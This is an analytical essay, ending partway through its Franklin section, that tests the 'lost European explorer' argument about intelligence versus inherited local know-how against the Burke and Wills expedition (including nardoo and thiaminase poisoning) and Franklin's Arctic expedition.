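# Lost European explorers as evidence that intelligence cannot replace local know-how

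## The argument and the dispute behind it

Humans occupy a larger range than any other land vertebrate, and foragers with stone tools had reached most of the world's habitats before farming began. Yet in the nineteenth century, several experienced and well-supplied parties of European explorers died in places where Indigenous people were raising families. These deaths are surprising if humans spread so widely because of their intelligence.

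According to the lost-explorer argument, those deaths show that intelligence cannot replace inherited know-how. This know-how is local and consists of the skills, recipes, tools and habits that let a community live in one particular place. The argument's main proponents are Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves. The argument has the following steps.

1. Capable, motivated and well-equipped outsiders have repeatedly run out of supplies in unfamiliar country, often with months or years in which to learn how to live there.
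2. Many of them died, and those who lived often owed their lives to local people.
3. In the same country, local people fed themselves and brought up children.
4. The outsiders were as intelligent as the locals.
5. What explains the two outcomes is local know-how, which the locals had learned from earlier generations and the outsiders lacked.
6. If intelligence could replace that know-how, the outsiders would have worked out enough of it to live.
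7. Therefore intelligence cannot replace inherited know-how.

The opening premises are matters of historical record, and neither side doubts that explorers and locals had the same innate intelligence. The argument depends mainly on premise 5, a claim about causes, and on premise 6, which assumes that the circumstances were a fair test of intelligence.

The evidence also covers a much shorter period than the conclusion drawn from it. According to the argument, foragers live by cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one person could have invented it all. The deaths of a hungry crew over two winters make it more plausible that a healthy person would fail over forty years, but they do not establish it.

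### How the argument got its name

Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, open with the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia to make the "simple point" that humans, unlike other animals, depend heavily on social learning for large and important parts of what they do. They were arguing against theories that leave social learning out. They argue that neither inborn mental programs nor a general ability to weigh costs and benefits gave the explorers the knowledge to make a fishing net or treat a poisonous seed. Henrich (2008), in *A Cultural Species*, retells the story almost unchanged and adds a comparison of how two African peoples make their bows.

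Boyd, Richerson and Henrich introduced the phrase "the lost European explorer experiment" in *The cultural niche* (2011), eight years after the first paper. They replaced Burke and Wills with Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition as the main example and wrote that history had repeated the experiment many times over several centuries. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) took the argument to a general audience, with a chapter called "Lost European Explorers" directly after one called "It's Not Our Intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander put the inference bluntly in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), arguing that native peoples cannot have got their techniques from a clever individual who reasoned them out, because then clever Europeans should have managed it too.

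The failure of stranded Europeans does not show how much reasoning went into the Fuegian arrow over the centuries, which is what the two sides disagree about. A Fuegian arrow-maker with a good idea has a working arrow to start from, decades to try the idea, and neighbours to feed him when it fails, all of which a stranded European lacks.

### The cognitive niche

The 2011 paper disputed the hypothesis that humans can live almost anywhere mainly because they adapt to new places through improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new problems within one lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect. John Tooby and Irven DeVore coined the term "cognitive niche" for this hypothesis in 1987, and Tooby, Leda Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Steven Pinker developed it.

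Cosmides and Tooby (2001), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, contrast improvisational intelligence with "dedicated intelligence", which solves a fixed set of problems that a species has faced for a very long time. A desert ant can walk straight home after wandering far for food, and a migrating bird can steer by the stars, but neither can use its skill for anything else. Improvisational intelligence uses facts that may hold only in a particular place and time. Cosmides and Tooby regard it as hard to build and hard to evolve, not simply a product of a big brain, and suspect that it depends on many dedicated abilities working together.

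Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, explains what such an ability would be good for. Almost everything an animal eats is part of some other organism that has evolved to avoid being eaten. Prey become faster or better armoured, plants become more poisonous, and the species that eat them slowly evolve countermeasures. A human who reasons about causes can devise a trap or a way to remove a poison within a single lifetime, too quickly for the prey to evolve a defence. Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters identified an occupied burrow by the insects at its mouth, smoked it, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. After several failed attempts at digging by ear, one of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. Pinker says that some of these techniques were handed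 down and some were improvised on the spot.

The hypothesis also has its own account of social learning, which is the hardest part of it to attack. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, point out that improvisation needs information that is hard to get. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa tips his arrows with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Genes could not have encoded that fact in advance, and it misleads anyone who applies it to the wrong species or life stage. If every hunter had to discover such things alone, improvising would take more effort than it was worth. Culture and language let many people over many generations use one person's discovery. Pinker adds that know-how is what economists call a nonrival good, since a man who teaches his neighbour to fish can still fish. Barrett and colleagues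 even accept that human knowledge accumulates like a ratchet, citing Richerson and Boyd.

Someone who holds this version of the hypothesis has no reason to be surprised that explorers died. A party of newcomers may reason well, but they have almost no local facts to reason from and nobody to share the work of finding them. The deaths seriously weaken the cruder view that intelligence alone is enough, and Boyd and colleagues are fairly careful to say that the evidence rules out only the sufficiency of cognitive ability *alone*. They use a different argument against the account based on shared work, drawing on mathematical models of imitation in which easy copying by itself leaves a population no better adapted than before.

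Their own hypothesis, the cultural niche, is that humans adapt mainly by copying and gradually improving inherited practices. In their example, you notice that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait in its sinew. You copy all three features, and your bow improves even though only the plait made the difference. Someone else combines the best local bow with a plait from the next village and gets a bow better than any in the previous generation, without anyone understanding how bows work. Pinker, by contrast, sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what people ordinarily call history.

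The two camps are closer than this suggests. Boyd and colleagues thank Barrett for comments on a draft of the paper in which they criticise him. The philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who are broadly sympathetic to Henrich, complain in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2016) that he resembles his opponents too much. They note that he treats the human talent for learning from others as a set of genetically evolved adaptations, much as Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby treat reasoning and language. They add that he never says exactly in his book what this special kind of learning is. Both camps believe in evolved minds that share knowledge, but they disagree about how that knowledge came to be good.

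### Whether people understand their own tools

Both hypotheses predict that foragers will have excellent equipment, so the equipment itself is not evidence for one over the other. Pinker cites Inuit parkas, kayaks and harpoons as products of the cognitive niche, while Boyd and colleagues describe much the same gear at length as a product of the cultural niche. In their 2011 paper, Boyd and colleagues therefore look for a prediction on which the hypotheses differ, and find one in what users know about their tools.

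If the cognitive niche account is right, a technique works because somebody figured out how it works and why it beats the alternatives, then passed on that explanation with the technique. A competent user should therefore often be able to give the explanation. If the cultural niche account is right, many techniques should be causally opaque, meaning that they work but their users don't know why. People would copy steps without knowing what they are for, and would seldom know whether a different design would work as well. Boyd and colleagues accept that some understanding may be passed on with a practice, but deny that the practice depends on it.

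One of their examples comes from Fiji, where food taboos reduce fish poisoning by keeping pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating sea creatures that often carry toxins. Women in the same communities follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, which would be surprising if an explanation had been handed down with the rule. Still, a taboo is a favourable case for opacity because toxins are invisible, whereas the purpose of a harpoon's point is easy to see.

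In the 2008 paper, Henrich also compares bows to consider whether hunters work out their designs alone. San hunters in the Kalahari use bows of a metre or less and leave their arrows unfeathered. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt some of the same large game with bows more than two metres long, at least six times as hard to draw, and feather their poisoned arrows. Henrich argues that if each hunter had found his own best design by trial and error, the variety would lie mostly within each group, but ethnographers find much of it between groups. This is strong evidence against solitary invention, but weaker evidence against the view of Barrett and colleagues, who also expect hunters to learn from one another.

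When an innovation's history survives, it can show a mixture of reasoning and luck. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it. He tried trailing a line, which failed, and then a wooden plate at the stern modelled on a ship's rudder, which worked badly. Younger hunters made crude copies of the plate and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where they happened to keep the kayak steady. Fifty years of small improvements followed. Boyd and colleagues use the story to illustrate lucky accidents and gradual refinement, but it begins with Reimer reasoning about how to solve a clear problem.

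The cases of lost explorers cannot show whether local people know why their recipes work, because a stranger who lacks the recipes goes hungry either way.

### What a natural experiment can isolate

Boyd and colleagues call the explorer cases natural experiments. In a natural experiment, events rather than a researcher create the comparison, so the groups may differ in more ways than the one of interest. If a researcher had randomly chosen which of several similar crews received local training, a difference in survival could be attributed to the training. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, imagine a cruder experiment in which a researcher parachutes twenty people and twenty capuchin monkeys into a central African forest without equipment and counts the survivors six months later. They would bet on the monkeys, and they say the human half of the experiment has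 already happened many times in history.

The historical cases do hold some things constant. Explorers and locals faced the same climate, had the same game to hunt, and belonged to the same species. This rules out two easy explanations, that nobody could have lived there and that the explorers were of unusually low intelligence.

Outsiders and locals could also differ in numbers, age, health and equipment, in whether they meant to settle or only pass through, and in their willingness to ask for help. Some of these differences strengthen the argument. Alexander observes that the parties consisted of strong young men with no children or old people to feed, which ought to have made survival easier. Others weaken it. Boyd and colleagues themselves mention scurvy and possible lead poisoning among Franklin's men, and a sick crew's failure is weak evidence of what healthy people can work out. And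 if cases were collected because the explorers were lost, they cannot show how often explorers in the same position survived.

Comparing two groups of outsiders is better, because it removes some of the differences between visitors and residents. Boyd and colleagues compare Franklin's men with Roald Amundsen's crew, who later wintered on the same island, learned from the Netsilik and survived. But the two groups also differed in ways other than know-how.

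### Three claims of different strength

Writers on the subject slide between three conclusions, and the explorers support them very unequally.

The claim that intelligence alone is not enough is close to the wording of the 2011 paper. A few cases in which capable people had a fair chance and failed would suffice to support it. Barrett and colleagues could agree with it, since on their account intelligence is of little use without local information.

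Some versions of the argument claim that intelligence matters little. Chudek and colleagues write that humans are "not very bright" and that the success of the species "is not due to our intelligence". The Conversations with Tyler episode *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution, WEIRD Societies* introduced Henrich as someone to whom intelligence is "overrated". The explorer cases cannot establish this claim, because explorers and locals were equally intelligent, so comparing them cannot show how much intelligence contributes. Boyd and colleagues make a separate argument from other species. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys far outdo opossums, yet none of them has spread as humans have. But in the same passage they grant that "sophisticated, flexible cognition is important too".

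One version of the argument holds that no amount of intelligence could replace local know-how. Chudek and colleagues come close to writing this into their definition of cumulative cultural evolution, which they say yields behaviour better adapted than any lone individual could devise in a lifetime, "regardless of how individually intelligent that person is". That may well be true of people, but extending it to any possible reasoner goes far beyond the evidence, all of which comes from minds within the human range of intelligence.

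This last claim is the one that would matter for a superhuman AI, meaning a system that reasons better than any human in nearly every field. The explorers had ordinary human intelligence, and such a system would by definition have more. Their deaths are evidence of its limits only if local know-how stays out of reach however good the reasoning becomes. The poison beetle suggests why someone might believe that. No general principle identifies which larva will kill an antelope, so somebody has to look, test or be told. But a better reasoner might need fewer tests or choose them better, and the explorers' deaths can't show how many fewer it would need.

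## Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

The Victorian Exploring Expedition, led by Robert O'Hara Burke, left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Its surgeon, Hermann Beckler, later told a Commission of Enquiry that it was as well equipped as any party that had left the colonies, according to Burke & Wills Web's *Minutes of Evidence*. Burke's second in command, William John Wills, was a surveyor and astronomer in his twenties. Wills had been apprenticed to his father, a surgeon, and had studied practical chemistry in London, where his lecturer expected that within two years few people in England would surpass him. His father records this in *Successful Exploration Through the Interior of Australia* (1863), his edition of his son's papers.

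Most of the evidence about the last months comes from Wills and John King. Wills kept a journal until a few days before he died, and Jackson printed most of it in his history of the expedition. King, the only survivor of the four who went to the north coast, testified to the Commission in December 1861.

### From the Gulf to an empty depot

In November 1860 Burke's advance party reached Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes through the desert near the border of Queensland and South Australia, and set up a depot. On 16 December Burke left for the Gulf of Carpentaria with Wills, King, a sailor named Gray, six camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. He hoped to reach the Gulf in six weeks but needed about eight. King testified that the camels could have carried more and that the party left behind at least as much food as it took, according to Burke & Wills Web. In February Burke and Wills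 reached salty tidal water but turned back without seeing the open sea.

Burke cut the rations almost as soon as they started south. For a month each man had a quarter pound of flour and ten sticks of dried meat a day, and as much portulac, a wild succulent, as he could gather. Gray complained of headaches and pains in his legs and back, and then King had severe pains too. Gray died on 16 or 17 April. The others could barely dig and spent a day burying him.

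On the evening of 21 April 1861, Burke, Wills and King rode into the depot on their last two camels with a pound and a half of dried meat. The depot party under William Brahe had left earlier that day. Following a message cut into a tree, the three men dug below it and found about 215 pounds of flour, sugar, rice, oatmeal and dried meat.

Wills and King wanted to follow their old track towards Menindee, on the Darling River, where the expedition had left its reserve stores. Burke preferred to go south-west to Mount Hopeless in South Australia, because the organising committee in Melbourne had assured him there was a cattle station within 150 miles, less than half the distance to Menindee. He buried a note explaining the plan, and the men filled in the hole to look as they had found it, without cutting a new mark on the tree.

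They set off on 23 April, and for a few days things went well. By the 26th, Wills wrote, the tied feeling in their legs had gone. Then one camel sank in quicksand and they had to shoot it. The channels they followed south split and vanished into dry ground, and by 10 May the second camel was dead.

Meanwhile William Wright, who was months late bringing up the supply party, had met Brahe on the way and ridden back with him to check the depot. They arrived on 9 May, stayed about a quarter of an hour, saw no sign of Burke, and left without opening the cache. That day Wills was walking back to his own camp farther down the creek, after two nights as a guest of the people who lived there.

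### The Yandruwandha

The Yandruwandha people of Cooper Creek sold the explorers fish on 24 April for some straps and matches, and on 2 May they gave them fish and cake. Burke and Wills gave them fish-hooks and sugar in return, though the two men would soon go hungry beside waterholes full of fish. On 7 May the Yandruwandha fed them until they could eat no more. The cake was made from what the Yandruwandha called nardoo.

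The explorers soon realised they needed to know where nardoo came from. On 10 May Wills searched for it without success because he was looking for a tree. Burke and King then spent several days searching for the Yandruwandha to ask them, but the camp had moved. According to King's narrative, which Wills's father also printed, the earlier visit had failed because Burke and Wills could not make their hosts understand that they wanted to find the plant themselves.

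King found nardoo by accident on 17 May, at the start of a second attempt to reach Mount Hopeless. It was a low plant like clover, and its hard little "seeds" covered the flat. The attempt ended some 45 miles from the creek for lack of water. By 24 May the three men were back, gathering nardoo as their main food and pounding it on a stone they had found at some empty huts. King recalled that the work was so slow that at first they had to mix the nardoo with an equal amount of flour.

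Wills set out alone for the depot on 27 May to leave a message. He passed women and children collecting nardoo, and about twenty people insisted on taking him to their camp for the night. On his way back on 3 June, a man named Pitchery gave him a pile of cooked fish, followed by nardoo cake and a large bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water. Wills returned the next day to find out whether the explorers could live with the group and what he could learn about their ways. The group kept him for two days and then gestured for him to leave.

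Relations had gone much worse at the main camp. The Yandruwandha brought Burke and King fish three days in a row. Then a Yandruwandha man took an oilcloth from a hut, and Burke chased him and fired a revolver over his head. Another man laid a boomerang on King's shoulder and threatened to hit him if he called for Burke, and King fired too. That night the Yandruwandha came back with cooked fish in nets. Burke knocked as many nets as he could from their hands and shouted to King to shoot. King explained that Burke feared the Yandruwandha would always be at the camp if he became too friendly. Burke and King picked up the fish and ate it. Soon afterwards a cooking fire destroyed their hut and nearly everything in it.

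On 7 June Wills persuaded the others to move closer to the Yandruwandha, but they found the camp empty. From then on the three men lived almost entirely on nardoo they gathered and pounded themselves, with an occasional crow and the last of the camel meat. Wills became too weak to gather it, then too weak to stand. On 20 June he wrote that they were getting four or five pounds of nardoo a day between them and that he could not understand why it did not agree with him. King seemed to do best on it, but by the 24th he too could no longer keep up the work.

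The three men agreed that Burke and King should look for the Yandruwandha, as Wills had been urging. Burke and King left Wills water, firewood and eight days' supply of pounded nardoo. Wills's last letter is dated 27 June and the last entry in his journal the 29th. Burke could hardly walk on the second day out and died the next morning. King found a bag of nardoo in a deserted hut, enough for a fortnight, and went back to Wills, but found him dead.

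King then followed footprints in the sand until the Yandruwandha heard his gun and came to meet him. They fed him, but after four days they told him to leave, as they had earlier told Wills to do. King pretended not to understand and followed them. He shot crows and hawks for them, and he washed a woman's sore arm and treated it with silver nitrate. After that, she and her husband gave him nardoo morning and night. Eventually the whole group treated him as one of themselves. Alfred Howitt's relief party found him with the Yandruwandha on 15 September, very weak and, in Howitt's words, "wasted to a shadow".

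### How nardoo could harm a man with a full stomach

Nardoo, *Marsilea drummondii*, is a small fern that grows on mudflats after floods. As the ground dries, the fern leaves behind hard spore cases a few millimetres long, which hold a starchy powder. The anthropologist Philip Clarke, in his chapter on the expedition in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), describes nardoo as a food for hard times that let people stay in the desert through long droughts. Preparing it took a great deal of work, and the Diyari, neighbours of the Yandruwandha, had a word for the lament of women in a drought that meant "always-pounding".

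The fern also contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine, or vitamin B1. A thiamine molecule has two ring-shaped parts joined by a short bridge. The enzyme breaks the bridge and replaces one of the rings with another small molecule, such as the amino acid proline. The body cannot rejoin the two halves. Someone who eats enough thiaminase can run short of thiamine even on a diet that contains plenty, according to Cornell University's guide to toxic plants, quoted in *Thiaminases*, a page of the plant compendium eflora.

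The same page quotes Barry McCleary and Bruce Chick's finding, published in 1977, that lush nardoo fronds had about a hundred times the thiaminase activity of bracken, a fern known to poison livestock. That figure probably overstates the explorers' dose, because they ate dry spore cases and Clarke notes that the activity is highest in green, growing plants.

The body needs thiamine to get energy from starch and sugar and to keep the nerves and heart working. It stores very little, and signs of deficiency tend to appear after 15 to 18 days of restricted intake. The men needed thiamine to use the starch in nardoo flour, but the flour also contained thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine. Wills wrote at the end that starvation on nardoo was "by no means very unpleasant" apart from the weakness, and that it satisfied his appetite, so he did not have the hunger that would ordinarily push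 someone to look for different food. Nor did any one meal make him suddenly ill, as can happen with silkworm larvae, which also contain thiaminase. *Thiamine Deficiency in Tropical Pediatrics* describes people in western Nigeria who began vomiting and felt dizzy within hours of eating the larvae, and who recovered within three days when doctors gave them thiamine.

### Did they have beriberi?

Severe lack of thiamine causes beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed in 1994 that thiaminase poisoning had given the explorers beriberi, and Clarke agrees. Several symptoms fit, since all three men became weak and unsteady in the legs and were badly affected by cold. The best evidence is King's later health. He developed peripheral neuropathy, lasting damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and had not fully recovered when he died in 1872,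 aged 33. Hunger alone seldom causes nerve damage that persists once a person is eating well again.

Other symptoms fit beriberi less well. *Naturally Occurring Food Toxins* and other reviews note that the disease usually reduces appetite, but Wills kept his. According to Cornell's guide, the men complained of oedema, or swelling, which is common in one form of beriberi, but Wills described his arms and legs as "nearly skin and bone". His pulse had fallen to 48, which is typical of starvation but does not rule out thiamine deficiency, since *Pteridium aquilinum (L.) Kuhn* (2026), a review of bracken poisoning, lists a slow heartbeat among the signs in affected horses.

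The timing also makes it harder to blame nardoo. On 1 June, only about two weeks after finding the nardoo field, Wills was so weak that he could barely cross small gullies. A man with low reserves might decline that fast, but the party had also been extremely weak in April, before any of them had tasted nardoo.

Beriberi probably contributed to both deaths and is the most likely cause of King's nerve damage, but nobody can tell how much of the decline in June it caused. Calder Chaffey, in *A Fern which Changed Australian History*, calls the fern the main cause of death. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* instead attributes the deaths to malnutrition, sped up by beriberi, an explanation that fits Wills's wasting better.

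### How did the Yandruwandha eat it safely?

Most retellings say that local people knew how to remove the poison from nardoo and the explorers did not. They disagree about the protective step, and there is little evidence of what people did at Cooper Creek. Neither Wills's journal nor King's narrative describes a Yandruwandha woman preparing nardoo from beginning to end. Both mention cakes, and Wills also mentions the raw paste.

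Thomas Bancroft came closest to giving a full recipe when he described the work at Annandale in south-west Queensland in 1894. People pounded the spore cases between two stones, mixed the flour with water, kneaded it into dough and baked it in the ashes. Clarke, who quotes him, summarises the wider record as pounding, sluicing and baking, but Bancroft's account has no separate washing step. Some writers treat roasting the cases before grinding them as the secret, but *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia*, from the Australian National Botanic Gardens, records that step for north-west Victoria.

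Heating is the easiest step to defend chemically. McCleary and Chick found that half the enzyme lost its activity at 60 to 65°C, and a damp cake baked right through gets hotter than that. *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* (2022) accordingly says cooking removes the danger from nardoo and similar foods. But another medical review, *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, says nardoo's thiaminase is an exception that can withstand high temperatures. According to Cornell's guide, cooking may not completely destroy the thiaminase in ferns.

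Even if cooking does work, it may not explain the difference between the explorers and the Yandruwandha. According to Cornell's guide, Burke and Wills ate their nardoo raw, but Wills had nardoo porridge for supper on 29 May, and King boiled the spore cases whole when the men had nothing to pound them with. Wills complained that nardoo would not agree with him "in any form". The Yandruwandha gave him raw paste on 3 June, and he gathered that they thought it a great delicacy.

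Chaffey says the water in that paste washes away or dilutes the enzyme. Pouring the water off can remove some of the enzyme, but people who drink the whole bowl swallow all the enzyme that was in the flour, however thin the paste. Sluicing might therefore help, but simple mixing should not. *Wernicke's encephalopathy* describes as speculation the idea that the explorers did not soak their nardoo for long enough.

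The remaining possibility is that nardoo was never made entirely safe and that people got by because they ate other things with it. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, a note from the gardens' volunteer guides, says that Aboriginal processing only partly neutralised the enzyme and that a varied diet supplied the vitamins. The Dig Tree's *Bush tucker* says that people had to eat nardoo with protein. Wills's journal gives this some support. When the Yandruwandha fed him nardoo, they nearly always gave him fish as well, and once a couple of fat rats. The explorers' worst decline came after 7 June, when the gifts of fish had stopped. But Wills wrote that day that they were all very weak despite having had plenty of fish.

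In December 1860 two other members of the expedition, a trooper named Lyons and a saddler named McPherson, got lost and ran out of food while carrying despatches to Burke. Dick, their Aboriginal guide, left them with local people at Torowoto and went for help. When Beckler reached them on 27 December, they had been living for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day, gathering and baking the nardoo themselves. Both survived, which shows that Europeans could prepare nardoo and live on it for a while. But they had eaten less of it than Burke and Wills, for a shorter time, and had not just walked to the Gulf and back, so their survival cannot show which step in the preparation protected them.

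Feeding studies do not settle the matter. Those cited in these reviews are mostly about bracken, which causes thiamine deficiency in horses, pigs, rats and sheep; horses show symptoms within a month on hay that is more than a fifth bracken. No study compares nardoo baked, washed, roasted, or eaten with fish. Baking together with a mixed diet is the most likely answer for Cooper Creek, because people in the region did both and each should help, but nobody has shown that either was enough. King's condition in September is another reason not to be too confident that the local preparation worked perfectly. He had lived for weeks on fish and on nardoo that Yandruwandha women had prepared, and he was still wasted and weak.

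### Hunger, scurvy and Burke

Starvation explains a good deal of the men's decline. They were eating four or five pounds of nardoo a day, or about 600 to 750 grams each. That much wheat flour would supply over 2,000 kilocalories, nearly enough for someone resting in camp. But pounded nardoo includes fragments of hard casing, and Wills was painfully constipated and unsure how much of it he was digesting, so the men may have got far less nourishment from it than from the same weight of flour. They were also doing heavy work in winter in the rags that had survived the fire, and Wills blamed the cold as well as hunger.

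The march had left Burke, Wills and King weak and exhausted, but King recovered quickly on the flour, oatmeal and sugar from the depot, and Wills improved too. Exhaustion alone does not explain why the men got worse again in June, when they were travelling less.

Scurvy, caused by lack of vitamin C, may have contributed to the leg pains in March and April, but it is a poor explanation for the deaths in June. Burke's party had eaten portulac for a month, and Wills was still gathering it on 31 May. His journal mentions no bleeding gums or reopened wounds, which he would have recognised as a former surgeon's apprentice. Scurvy did kill men in Wright's supply party, which had found no portulac on its route, and Beckler testified that it was the primary cause of every death there.

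Burke's leadership and the missed meeting at the depot explain why the men were eating nardoo at all, so they are consistent with these medical causes. Wills blamed others, writing that Brahe had explicit instructions to wait and telling his father that the committee had neglected the men. His letter to his father is not a neutral source, because he read it aloud to Burke and King, and King said that Wills added the complaint about the committee at Burke's suggestion. King also remembered Burke telling one of the depot party that they might leave if he was not back in a few months, and Brahe had waited for more than four months.

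Clarke puts more weight on Burke's earlier decision to continue to Cooper Creek without an Aboriginal guide while racing a rival explorer, John McDouall Stuart. Guides from the Darling had taken the party part of the way, and others went with it as far as Bulloo. A man from the Darling would not have known Cooper Creek as its own people did, but he would have had general bush skills and some chance of making himself understood. Dick had given Lyons and McPherson this kind of help.

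### What better reasoning could have changed

Gray's death was perhaps the easiest to prevent, though Wills suspected that drink had already ruined Gray's health. Burke expected the journey to take six weeks each way through country he did not know, and he packed only twelve weeks' food although he had more food and room to carry it. Even without local know-how, anyone could see that this left no margin for delay, and the journey took eighteen weeks.

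Burke and Wills might have lived if they had cut a fresh date into the tree on 22 April. Wright and Brahe would have seen it on 9 May, when Burke, Wills and King were only a few days' walk down the creek with a camel that had just collapsed. Jackson defends them, arguing that they had no reason to expect Brahe back so soon. But they were hoping for a relief party from somebody, and the mark would have taken a few minutes.

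Heading for Mount Hopeless was a more reasonable mistake. From what Burke had been told, it was a much closer refuge, and his party was too weak to chase Brahe. If they had followed the old track, they might well have met Wright and Brahe coming the other way, but they could not have known that.

The poison was harder to identify, because nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed. Wills still got some way towards the answer. In his last letter he wrote that they were starving less from a lack of food than from "the want of nutriment in what we can get", and in his final journal entry he decided that the local starchy food was almost worthless without something added to it. He was right that something was missing, but he thought it was fat and sugar. To find out what it was, he would have had to compare several diets over several weeks, and by then he had only one food and was dying. His only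 experiment, on 15 June, was to eat less nardoo and chew tobacco.

The Burke and Wills case is weaker support for the lost-explorer argument than its fame suggests. Three intelligent men did not work out how to live at Cooper Creek, but they were already run down, had lost most of their equipment, and had only about six weeks between finding nardoo and the first deaths. Those conditions are a harsh test of how well intelligent people can improvise. The popular moral, that they died because they did not know the detoxifying step, also assumes that someone has identified that step.

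Burke and Wills both tried to learn from the Yandruwandha. Burke had spent days looking for them to ask about nardoo, and Wills went to live with them for that purpose. But Burke refused to learn on the night he knocked the fish out of people's hands, and his behaviour may have ruined the men's best chance. They had to learn by watching and tasting, without a common language, from hosts who were generous but did not want permanent guests. They picked up how to gather and pound the spore cases, but would have missed any step they could not see.

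King outlived Burke and Wills because he kept following the Yandruwandha and made himself useful to them, and they fed him. Women pounded his nardoo and men shared their fish. But his narrative gives no sign that he ever found out what, if anything, the women did differently from the explorers when they prepared the nardoo.

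## The Franklin expedition at King William Island

Burke, Wills and King were worn out and had lost most of their equipment before they had to feed themselves. Sir John Franklin's men seemed much better off, with two Royal Navy ships, food for three years and, by Boyd and colleagues' count, two years to learn how to live in the Arctic. If that count is right, their expedition was a much fairer test of what intelligent outsiders can work out for themselves.

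The Franklin expedition is also harder to study because nobody survived and the main written record of its last two years is a single sheet of paper. The rest of the evidence comes from bones, abandoned equipment and the memories of Inuit who met some of the men or found their bodies.

### The loss of the two crews

HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror* sailed from England on 19 May 1845 to complete a north-west passage, a sea route to the Pacific around the top of North America. Five of the 134 men went home from Greenland for medical or disciplinary reasons, which left 129. The crews spent the first winter at Beechey Island, where three men died. In the summer of 1846 the ships went south through Peel Sound, and on 12 September the ice closed around them off the north-west coast of King William Island. The ships drifted with the ice for 19 months (Swanston, Varney and colleagues, 2018, *Franklin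 expedition lead exposure*).

In May 1847 Commander James Fitzjames wrote "All well" on the surviving note the expedition left on the island. The ice did not break up that summer. By April 1848 nine officers and fifteen men were dead, including Franklin. Most of them seem to have died in the third winter (Millar 2023, *Victorian prescience*).

On 22 April 1848 the remaining 105 men left the ships under Captain Francis Crozier. They hauled boats and tons of supplies across 28 kilometres of sea ice to the island, and four days later they set out for the Back River on the mainland, a journey of 400 kilometres. From there they hoped to reach a Hudson's Bay Company post. None of them reached the river. Stenton (2018), in *Finding the dead*, lists 35 places where people have found or reported remains, but considers about a third of the identifications poorly supported. One skeleton that had been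 identified as a Franklin sailor for more than a century turned out in 1981 to be Inuit.

At Erebus Bay, less than 100 kilometres from the ships, archaeologists have found bones from at least 21 of the men. At Terror Bay, about 25 kilometres farther on, Inuit found a tent camp with around 30 bodies. If that number is right, about half of the 105 men died in the first third of the journey.

### What the Netsilik knew

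King William Island is part of the homeland of the Netsilik, a group of Inuit who had lived there for almost a thousand years. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Netsilik got through winters with average temperatures between −25 and −35°C.

The best parkas came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Caribou hair holds air and insulates better than the fur of seals or polar bears. Netsilik women repeatedly stretched, scraped and moistened the hides until they were soft, then sewed them with thread made from caribou sinew. Hunters wore five layers on their feet, and the women sewed waterproof boots with a double stitch, using needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the thread.

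Families spent the winter on the sea ice in snow houses about three metres high. An entrance tunnel set lower than the main room kept heat in, and skins hung inside the walls, so the air could reach 10 to 20°C while the snow behind the skins stayed near freezing. With no trees for firewood, people cooked and melted ice for drinking water over soapstone lamps that burned seal fat through a wick of moss.

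The fat came from seals, which hunters caught at breathing holes. As the sea freezes, each seal claws several holes in the ice and keeps them open all winter. The hunters first had to choose ice with snow on it, because a seal can hear footsteps on bare ice and will stay away. They worked as a team to watch as many holes as possible. At each hole a man broke the icy crust with the sharpened bear bone at the butt of his harpoon, then sniffed to check whether a seal still used it. He probed the chamber inside with a long curved piece of antler to learn its shape and plan his thrust. Next he covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down stirred, he struck straight down with all his weight. The harpoon's head came off in the seal with a line of braided sinew attached, and he held the line until the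 animal tired and he could pull it onto the ice.

That makes about ten steps, not counting those for making the harpoon. A stranger who watched a hunt could copy several of them and might guess what the down was for. But he could easily overlook the sniffing or the choice of ice, and he could not tell from a long wait at an empty hole which step he had got wrong.

The techniques also depend on one another. A man cannot stand still for hours at −30°C without very warm clothes, the best clothes are made from skins taken the previous autumn, and the lamp burns fat from seals he has already caught. A party that comes ashore in April can't easily pick up these skills one at a time. Franklin's men had substitutes, including wool, stoves and preserved food, which had kept nearly all of them alive for two years.

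### Lead, scurvy and zinc

In the 1980s Owen Beattie and his team found 228 parts per million of lead in the bones of one sailor from King William Island. Later measurements of expedition bones from the island averaged about 138, while bones of nineteenth-century Inuit averaged about 5. The ships had carried some 8,000 tins of food sealed with lead solder, and the mix of lead isotopes in the tins resembled that in the bones. Many people concluded that the tins had poisoned the crews, but a high level of lead in bone does not show when a man absorbed it, and sailors may already have had high levels before they left England.

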